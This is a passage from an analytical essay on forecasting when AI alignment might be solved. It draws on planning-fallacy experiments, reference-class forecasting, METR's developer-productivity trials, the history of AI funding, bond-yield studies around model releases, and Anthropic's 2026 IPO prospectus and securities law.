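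Forecasting platforms avoid this problem by asking what people will say. The Metaculus question on OpenAI depends on an announcement, and another depends on the opinions of alignment experts in 2029. These questions will have answers, but the answers may not show whether alignment has been solved, because a company can announce a solution that doesn't work and experts can share the same mistaken view. The tournament's organisers took a similar approach to AGI by asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. Superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that he would by 2030.

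The few dated predictions about alignment research whose deadlines have passed concern intermediate steps toward a solution. John Wentworth predicted in 2022 that the field would soon converge on one problem. It did not, but he had given the prediction only a 40% chance, so it was hardly a mistake. Leike's interim targets for OpenAI lapsed when the company disbanded his team. A couple of cases are too few to judge calibration.

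Even a clear "no" would do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose weak AGI arrives in 2027 with the control problem unsolved. A forecaster who gave a solution a 1% chance put 99% on that outcome, and one who gave it a 10% chance put 90% on it. The result favours the more pessimistic forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 24 independent questions of this kind, all ending in "no", to favour her by ten to one, and the field has asked only a handful.

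## Experiments on misjudged deadlines and confident advice

Nobody can yet score forecasts about alignment, but psychologists have long studied how people misjudge the time their own work will take. John Wentworth kept his public odds of success modest with one of their findings, the planning fallacy, in mind.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking is sometimes the reason, but people often make the same mistake even when underestimating hurts them.

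Kahneman and Tversky argue that planners misjudge deadlines because they concentrate on the project in front of them. A builder can see that a strike, a late delivery and a month of storms are each unlikely, but so many things could delay the building that the chance of at least one happening may be high. They suggest asking how long similar projects usually take. Psychologists call this the outside view, and call planning from a project's own details the inside view.

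### Students who finished late

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada when they would hand in the theses they were finishing. Each student gave a best estimate, as well as dates for if everything went as well or as badly as it could. On average they took 55.5 days.

| Forecast | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
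|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the real delays were longer. The average thesis took a week longer than the worst-case forecast, but that difference could easily be chance. The last column is better evidence, because fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case dates, when nearly all of them should have.

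The estimates were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). A researcher's schedule may therefore be a good guide to which of her projects will take longest, even if all her dates are too early.

In a second study, students felt 74% sure they would finish an academic project by the date they predicted, but only 37% of them did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference. Among students whose project had a deadline set by someone else, 81% met the deadline but only 39% met their own prediction. An outside deadline can help a lot when people know how to do the work and mainly have to start it, but it is less likely to help with a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

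Buehler and colleagues also recorded students thinking aloud while they made predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for finishing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and only 1% were about past problems. Students blamed passing circumstances more for their own past delays than for their friends'. Someone who thinks this way can remember many late projects and still see no reason to expect the next one to be late.

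The next study tested whether recalling past work made predictions more accurate. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled when they usually finished such work, but their predictions were as optimistic as anyone's. Others also worked out when they would finish this exercise if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. On average, this group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days.

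But the group's individual predictions were still wrong by about two days, no better than the other groups'. The exercise had made some people too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of people who were still too optimistic. Moving every predicted date for solving alignment later to allow for the planning fallacy might similarly correct the average without making any single date more reliable.

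### How long similar projects took

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' estimates of the time they needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

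The teams that gave up also affect the forecast. Suppose that 40% of teams never finish and the rest finish at times spread evenly between seven and ten years. Half of the successful teams finish within eight and a half years, but it takes nine and a half years for half of all teams to finish.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the expert's answer into a method called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds how their results varied, and estimates where the new project falls in that range. In 2004, Britain's transport department and Treasury decided to use the method for large transport projects.

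Flyvbjerg's evidence is mostly about costs. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) compares final costs with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. On average, dams cost 96% more than estimated, rail projects 40% more and roads 24% more. His earlier paper found that transport cost forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years, although planners' models and data had supposedly improved.

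His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023), a training company, that of more than 16,000 projects in their database, just under half finished on budget and 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. Another clip, Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), adds that 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. For alignment, the promised benefit matters most, since a method that arrives on schedule is no help if it doesn't work.

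Flyvbjerg doubts that honest optimism explains the largest overruns. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman eventually agreed that both honest error and deliberate understatement affect projects, and that deliberate understatement matters more when a lot of money depends on approval. Unlike Buehler's students, founders of AI companies have investors to persuade, so reminding them of past delays may not change the dates they announce.

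### Which class alignment belongs to

Someone who wants an outside view of alignment could choose from several classes, and they give very different answers:

| Possible class | What happened | Main difference from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment programmes with dates | Nobody has yet reached the original goal | Only a few cases |
| Large construction projects | Average cost overruns of 24 to 96% | Builders know the methods and can tell when they have finished |
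| AI milestones that experts predicted | Chess took about four times as long as predicted, and an olympiad gold medal less than a quarter as long | Everyone accepts the test |
| Making steam engines safe | Well over a century | Engineers could learn from accidents |

If someone estimates four years for alignment, these reference classes could support a forecast of anything from one year to more than a hundred. The forecast would depend almost entirely on the choice of class, and a forecaster could pick the one that supports what she already believes. Reference-class forecasting works well for a new railway because people broadly agree on which past projects are similar.

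Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this difficulty when they wrote that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Half a century later, that question still has no single answer, because most children with the most common childhood leukaemia now recover, while acute myeloid leukaemia still kills most adults who get it. Solving alignment could turn out the same way, with methods that work for some systems and fail for others.

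Claims that a project is unique still deserve some suspicion. Flyvbjerg reports that managers of computing projects who see their project as unique do significantly worse than others. NASA's leaders refused to treat even the Apollo programme as exceptional. When engineers estimated its cost at $10 billion, the leaders told them not to assume that everything would work, and eventually asked Congress for $20 billion. Apollo finished on budget. But NASA's leaders argued that the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing already existed, whereas Leike and Hubinger deny that the equivalent exists for aligning superintelligence.

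As a partial solution, Kahneman and Tversky suggest that even when two new technologies have little in common, forecasters can compare the percentages by which their developers overran their plans. Alignment researchers could do this for work with a clear end, such as building a tool that finds a planted flaw in a model. If a group's last twenty projects of this kind took 1.6 times as long as planned, it has good reason to multiply its next estimate by 1.6. Such a record would have helped people judge OpenAI's target of finding trustworthy techniques by mid-2025. It would have been much less useful for judging the plan's final year, which depended on the AI researcher itself.

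### A plan with five steps

OpenAI's Superalignment plan needed at least five things to go right. The team had to receive its computing power, find techniques that would make an AI researcher trustworthy, build that researcher, have it align superintelligence, and convince other experts that it had succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had an 80% chance of being on time and that the steps were independent. The chance that all five were on time would be

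0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of almost 96%.

People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The second was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of success and the first had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the 90% and don't adjust it down enough.

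The 33% figure is easy to misuse because real steps are rarely independent. If fast AI progress made every step easier, the steps would tend to succeed together, and the overall chance could be as high as 80%. Finishing one step early can also make up for a delay on another. And a critic can make any plan look unlikely to succeed by splitting it into more steps, since ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. The chance assigned to each step should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, which often makes it higher than the step's chance on its own.

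People in the same experiment also underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would happen, which is a reason for hope. If five independent approaches to alignment each had a 20% chance of working by some date, the chance that at least one worked would be 67%. How promising a field looks therefore depends a good deal on whether its projects are steps in one plan or alternatives to one another.

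### Programmers who felt faster

Many AI timelines rely on people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large software projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

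| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers were slower with AI but finished the study believing it had made them faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also difficult for AI, since the programmers already knew their code very well and their projects had strict standards. Only 44% had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows other programmers down, or that later models would slow these programmers down.

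METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (about 1.2x speed) and the new ones took 4% less (about 1.04x). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they chose. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If a programmer working without AI spent a fifth of her time on such tasks, and AI made no difference to the rest, AI would make her 1.2 times as fast overall, but an experiment that left those tasks out would measure no effect. METR had also cut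 the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated how much of the speed-up METR had missed. Using values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, it found a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% overall in METR's data. The 20% figure is still far below the speed-ups people usually report.

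### Timelines that rely on people's own reports

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers for how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures can differ because people can save a lot of time on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

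METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overreacted to it. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed tenfold or greater gains in value on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented.

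The uplift model extrapolates the growth of the extra speed that AI gives programmers, so its forecast depends heavily on the choice between speed and value. Starting from 1.4x instead of 3x means starting with a fifth of the extra speed, about 2.3 doublings behind. At five months per doubling, that delays the predicted date by almost a year if the required level stays the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo defends self-reports by arguing that a constant exaggeration cancels out when one looks only at growth. METR's first trial shows how that can fail. The programmers believed they were working at 1.25x speed, a gain of 0.25, but their measured speed was 0.84x, a loss of 0.16. Multiplying by a constant exaggeration factor cannot turn a loss into a gain. If AI gave some programmers no net help in early 2025 but did help them a year later, their extra speed has no meaningful doubling time over that year.

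The survey answers also imply slower growth than Kokotajlo assumed. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from 2x to 20x takes 29 months instead of 21. However, respondents gave the 1.3x figure from memory, and it is close to the gain that the programmers in the trial wrongly believed they were getting at the time.

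These results don't rule out that AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies. Their staff use newer models on different work, and the companies have records of results as well as opinions. But a timeline based mainly on how fast people feel they are working should have a range wide enough to include a starting speedup close to zero. Surveys would also be more useful if companies sometimes took AI away from randomly chosen staff for a month, as METR suggests for a future survey.

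### From theses and dams to alignment

Like alignment researchers, students, builders and programmers have to predict how long their own work will take. According to the later paper *Backward planning*, researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks. Flyvbjerg objects that most experiments on optimism used students in simple laboratory exercises. This objection applies less to the thesis study, because those students were finishing real work that mattered to them.

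The tendency to underestimate how long work will take probably carries over to alignment better than the size of the error does. Psychology students and dam builders know that projects like theirs can be finished. A researcher who doesn't know whether her approach can work has another reason to be late, and may never finish, so the thesis students' overrun of about 64% is a poor guide to how late an alignment programme might be.

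AI could produce the opposite error. No student in 1994 expected a tool to arrive halfway through the thesis and do most of the remaining work, but many alignment plans count on something like that. If such a tool arrives, forecasts based on past human projects will overestimate how long alignment takes. The trials of programmers measured how AI affects working time, but their tasks took hours and had a clear end, so the trials provide little evidence about whether AI helps people choose a good research question.

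Unlike all three groups, company leaders have power over the work they predict. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which people who were made to feel powerful underestimated the time for a task more than others did. This suggests that a chief executive's date may need a larger correction than a researcher's, although feeling powerful for an hour in an experiment is very different from running a company.

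### Confident forecasters and their listeners

Experts in other fields also give ranges that are too narrow. In one study that Flyvbjerg describes, finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock-market return. The return fell outside the range 67% of the time, rather than the 20% their confidence implied. Tversky and Kahneman report that in most such studies, about 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Rewarding people for good calibration did not remove the error.

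Customers may encourage experts to be overconfident. Flyvbjerg cites evidence that the experts most in demand are also the most overconfident, and concludes that people will pay more for confidence than for expertise. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly argues that few people would buy a financial analyst's forecasts if the analyst admitted how often they were wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but being in demand could also make experts more sure of themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare advisers who are equally accurate and differ only in how sure they sound.

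A detailed story can also make a forecast more convincing than it should be. Tversky and Kahneman found that people feel surer of a prediction when all the evidence agrees, even if it agrees only because each piece repeats the others. For example, they are more confident predicting the final grade of a student with all Bs than that of a student with a mixture of As and Cs. A scenario such as *AI 2027* has to fit together to be readable, so its coherent detail isn't a reason to believe it, though the detail does help people check it later.

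However, people who hear an optimistic prediction can discount it. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues showed 123 new students the predictions others had made for the computer exercise and asked when those people would really finish. The students doing the exercise had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, so they recognised the optimism but overcorrected for it. Observers who saw only the other person's plans were only slightly more optimistic than those who saw how that person had done in the past.

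Benjamin Todd's scores for AI forecasts show a similar pattern, in which company leaders' forecasts were mostly too early and the public's were too late. The causes may differ, since the observers in the experiment were wrong partly because the students finished this exercise earlier than they said they usually did. Someone who hears a company's date for solving alignment has reason to move it later, but the experiment doesn't support assuming that the largest correction is the most accurate.

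## What bold timelines have done to investment

Investors who believe optimistic dates can lose money. It is hard to tell whether investors do believe them, because companies tend to announce dates when they also have a better product or higher revenue to show. If investment then rises, the date may have had no effect.

Showing that a timeline caused an investment requires estimating what would have happened without the timeline. The best evidence comes from funders who gave their reasons at the time and from prices that moved just after people learned something new about the pace of AI. The popular history of AI funding often relies on neither when it attributes "AI winters" to governments cutting funding after researchers promised too much.

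### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he approved of work on factory automation and on the brain, but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence that would join the two. He wrote that theorem proving and other areas had disappointed people's hopes. British support for AI then fell.

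Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council had steered this apparently independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's worries about cost. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might have rejected Michie's work even if AI researchers had kept all their promises.

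Nine years after his report, Lighthill claimed that the changes that followed it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", though he was not a neutral judge. The missed promises gave the council an argument for cutting funding, but the fact that the cut came after them doesn't show that they caused it.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War and before Lighthill's report, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lighthill's report led the department to set up its own review. After the report and the review, the department's research agency, DARPA, moved money from robotics to work for specific missions. This is better evidence of cause because officials were responding to the report itself, but they were already under pressure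 from the law to make the same kind of change.

DARPA's speech programme is a clearer case of a disputed promise costing a field money. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to developing a computer that could understand continuous speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words, and planned to fund five more years. One system, HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems, some of DARPA's managers considered the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the second five years. When it returned to speech recognition in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers in advance.

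Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, so a few elite laboratories may well have suffered while the field grew.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a project to build a new kind of computer that would reason logically using many processors at once. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. By the time the project ended in 1992, it had produced five models of parallel computer, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

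In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel wrote that the project's economic impact so far was probably "close to zero", though he considered this the wrong test for basic research. He also thought the public had mistaken the project's long-term vision for its final targets.

The project had a larger effect on spending abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who pioneered expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column for the same magazine, Haigh concludes that fear of Japan persuaded Western governments to spend. Britain and Europe started their own programmes, and in 1983 DARPA announced a ten-year plan costing $1 billion, more than twice what Japan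 spent. Total US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

There is good evidence in this case that a bold plan caused investment, because Feigenbaum used the Japanese plan as his main argument for public money and his campaign succeeded. The plan does not account for the whole billion dollars, since DARPA also promised Congress direct military uses. Feigenbaum founded three AI companies, so he had a financial interest in people taking the plan seriously.

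At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI Winter". He imagined that autonomous vehicles would fail, start-ups would close and funders would refuse anything connected with AI. Much of this had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle in late 1987, and contractors on its other large projects struggled to meet their milestones.

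Missed milestones were only one cause. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the expensive machines that many AI programs ran on, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. Expert systems also turned out to need experts to maintain them. The computer maker DEC, which said its systems saved more than $40 million a year, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989, a number few companies could afford.

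Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea that many thought impractical. Start-ups sold both, but relational databases became standard and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. This suggests that whether customers could use the product mattered more than how bold its inventors' claims were.

### Why AI timelines should affect interest rates

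Economists can study what investors believe about the future by looking at today's prices, which those beliefs affect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either very fast growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or not to survive, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

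In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the risk that they won't live to see it, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

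Investors are not certain of either future, but even a modest probability should have a visible effect. The following table keeps the same values of ρ and σ and asks what people would pay for a bond that returns $100, adjusted for inflation, in ten years:

| What investors expect | Price of the bond today | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1% a year | $82 | 2.0% |
| A 20% chance of growth of 30% a year, otherwise 1% | $67 | 4.1% |
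| A 20% chance of extinction within ten years, otherwise growth of 1% | $66 | 4.3% |

In the second row, people may be almost 14 times richer when the bond pays, so they would hardly notice the $100. In the third, there may be nobody to collect it. These two rates are nearly the same, so a high rate could not show whether investors expected alignment to succeed or fail.

Chow and colleagues also compared countries and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. The theory has exceptions, such as when AI might make some people richer and others poorer. People may then save more in case they lose, which pushes rates down.

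### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how US government bonds respond to AI model releases. Their first version covered models released in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the annual returns that bond buyers receive, fell around the releases by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The theory suggests that an impressive model should instead raise long-term yields.

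Many other events move bond yields, so the economists compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as large as the real one had about a 4% probability of arising by chance, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%. A second test, which shifted the yields in time instead of shuffling the dates, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for an effect is therefore reasonable in the shorter window and weak in the longer one.

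They also used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the first group. Yields changed little around the other 13 dates, so setbacks in this timeline had no clear effect on bond prices. Those 13 releases may not have been real setbacks, because they looked like mildly good news on other questions about AI's abilities.

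This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how markets respond to timelines. But forecasters and bond investors were both reacting to the release of new models. Even if those releases caused the whole change in yields, that would not show that an executive can influence investment by naming a date.

The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median open release, and with those models included, the cumulative effect of AI releases was hard to distinguish from zero. The original sample had implied that a couple of years of releases lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, from an average of around 4.25%, which seems implausibly large.

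If the fall is real, economists still disagree about what investors were thinking. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to expect slower growth after good news about AI.

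Other economists have proposed solutions to this puzzle. One is that the gains from AI may go mostly to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

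Another explanation is that faster growth would make American government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Howard Kung and James Paron, points out that tax revenue rises much faster with growth than public spending does. By its calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. Ten-year bond yields fell by 0.09 points over the 15 days around a release. On these figures, investors would have raised their growth forecast by only a little over 0.01 points per release.

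The same fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect slightly slower growth or slightly faster growth. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may be good for bonds because people will save more as a precaution and public finances will improve. Neither reason depends on a particular date for AGI. If these explanations are right, low interest rates are much weaker evidence that AGI is far away than Chow and colleagues first thought.

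### What investors are paying for in 2026

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2026) written mostly by AI, suggests a further reason to buy AI shares. People who fear that AI will take their income may buy the shares as insurance, paying a high price without believing that AI will be good for them.

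Shares can also fall when AI improves, even if the news gives little reason to think AGI will take longer. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently needed little computing power to train.

Anthropic's financial results offer a more ordinary explanation for much of the investment, since they might have attracted investors who gave no thought to AGI. On 26 October 2026, the company published the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, reports that it is seeking capital to build more AI infrastructure. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $16.3 billion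 in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of $974 million.

Anthropic's spending plans still require much more growth. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in payments for computing power over the next eight to ten years, or $53 to 66 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. To keep that share, it would need revenue of $110 to 138 billion a year, two to three times its second-quarter pace. Quarterly revenue had more than doubled since the first quarter, so investors could accept this plan by assuming that the recent trend would continue for a while, without believing in superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the total commitments at about $800 billion, which would require more growth.

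Anthropic's prospectus gives timelines a role. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. So investors are paying partly for research that Anthropic expects its AI to speed up. The accounts don't show how much of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised depended on that expectation and how much on sales.

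Spending on AI has not obviously slowed when forecasters have pushed back their timelines. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than ever after the AI Futures Project pushed back its dates in December 2025. This sequence doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that customers buy tools they find useful without waiting for forecasters to agree about AGI.

### Money for alignment research

Short timelines should affect which alignment projects look worth funding. Suppose superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving in any given year, and a project is useless unless it finishes first. A two-year project then has a 56% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has less than 6%. The longer project would have to be ten times as valuable to be an equally good use of money. If the yearly chance is only 5%, the longer project needs to be one and a half times as valuable.

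This calculation undervalues theory, because an unfinished theory may still be useful. If AI systems take over alignment research, as Leike and Hubinger expect, they could continue from where people left off. Funders with short timelines might then favor theoretical work that AI could easily continue, rather than a practical project on a model that will soon be obsolete.

Some funders have given short timelines as a reason for spending. OpenAI began its December 2023 announcement of $10 million in alignment grants by saying that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. This is direct evidence that a timeline played a part, though OpenAI also had other reasons to pay for outside research, including its reputation.

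The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent years on long-term theory, but in 2024 it said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and turned most of its effort to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. Slow progress in its own research was as much a reason as fast progress in AI, so timelines explain only part of the change.

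But short timelines have not ended funding for theory. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory and game theory. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had launched the "moonshot" safety projects it had planned, and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Ambitious work therefore received money while many people expected AGI soon, though it is unclear from these examples whether it would have received more with longer timelines.

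Even if bold timelines have drawn money into alignment, all these sums are tiny beside what companies spend on making AI more capable. By Huxiu's figures, OpenAI's $10 million would cover less than two hours of Anthropic's computing commitments.

### What companies may legally promise

American law gives much more protection to claims about the future than to claims about the present. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forecasts by public companies from private lawsuits. This protection usually applies if the company labels the forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors who sue cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Courts also dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it.

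Executives run little legal risk when they say "we will change the world with AGI", or when they name a date and warn that the company may miss it, but they run a much greater one when they claim that a product already does something it doesn't. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for falsely claiming to use AI in their work. In April 2025 it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors completed them by hand. If the accusation is true, Nate's investors lost money because they believed a false claim about what the app could already do, rather than a bold timeline.

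Courts have drawn a similar line in cases about Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly predicted that its cars would soon drive themselves. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by shareholders, largely because the law protected Tesla's statements about its plans and the shareholders had not shown that its other statements were knowingly false. In 2025 another judge there allowed Tesla's customers to sue as a group. Their case rests partly on Tesla's statement that its cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, which was a claim about the present. The judge did not decide whether this was true.

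Under these rules, announcing a bold date carries little legal risk. But the 1995 protection doesn't cover private companies selling shares, or statements any company makes in its initial public offering. Investors who buy in that offering can sue over a false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The rules don't show that investors act on bold dates, and courts dismiss lawsuits over puffery partly because they assume investors ignore it.

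### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic therefore had to choose its words carefully in its prospectus. It wrote, as quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects its AI to be improving at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the automation of that research is a plausible cause.

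This statement is more useful to an investor than most of the dated ones company leaders have made, because it refers to a written definition and describes a change in the pace of research that outsiders can partly check. It is still vague, since "imminently" could mean a week or several months, and "may" could mean almost any probability.

Cotra uses METR's November assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. American courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a risk when it has already happened. If Cotra is right, the prospectus's wording, "may imminently", was too weak. But METR's estimate of a doubling was uncertain, and Anthropic filed the prospectus before METR published the estimate, so the company had good reason to be cautious.

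The warning could also attract or deter investors, since some will see AI that speeds up its own development as a reason to buy and others will see it as a danger the company may not be able to control. Huxiu counts nine safety risks in the prospectus, six of them about AI itself, including AI that helps people build weapons or improves itself. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. Nobody could measure the market's reaction when the prospectus appeared, because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded and investors learned about the threshold and the company's 1,300% revenue growth from the same document.

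## What missed and revised timelines have done to trust

Most people can't check a timeline themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust whoever gave it. A broken promise and a wrong forecast damage that trust differently. If a company promises computing power to its safety team and doesn't deliver it, that is evidence about its priorities, because the company could choose whether to deliver. A forecaster who predicts advanced AI by 2027 can't control when it arrives, so an error counts mainly against her judgement.

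### What people said on leaving OpenAI

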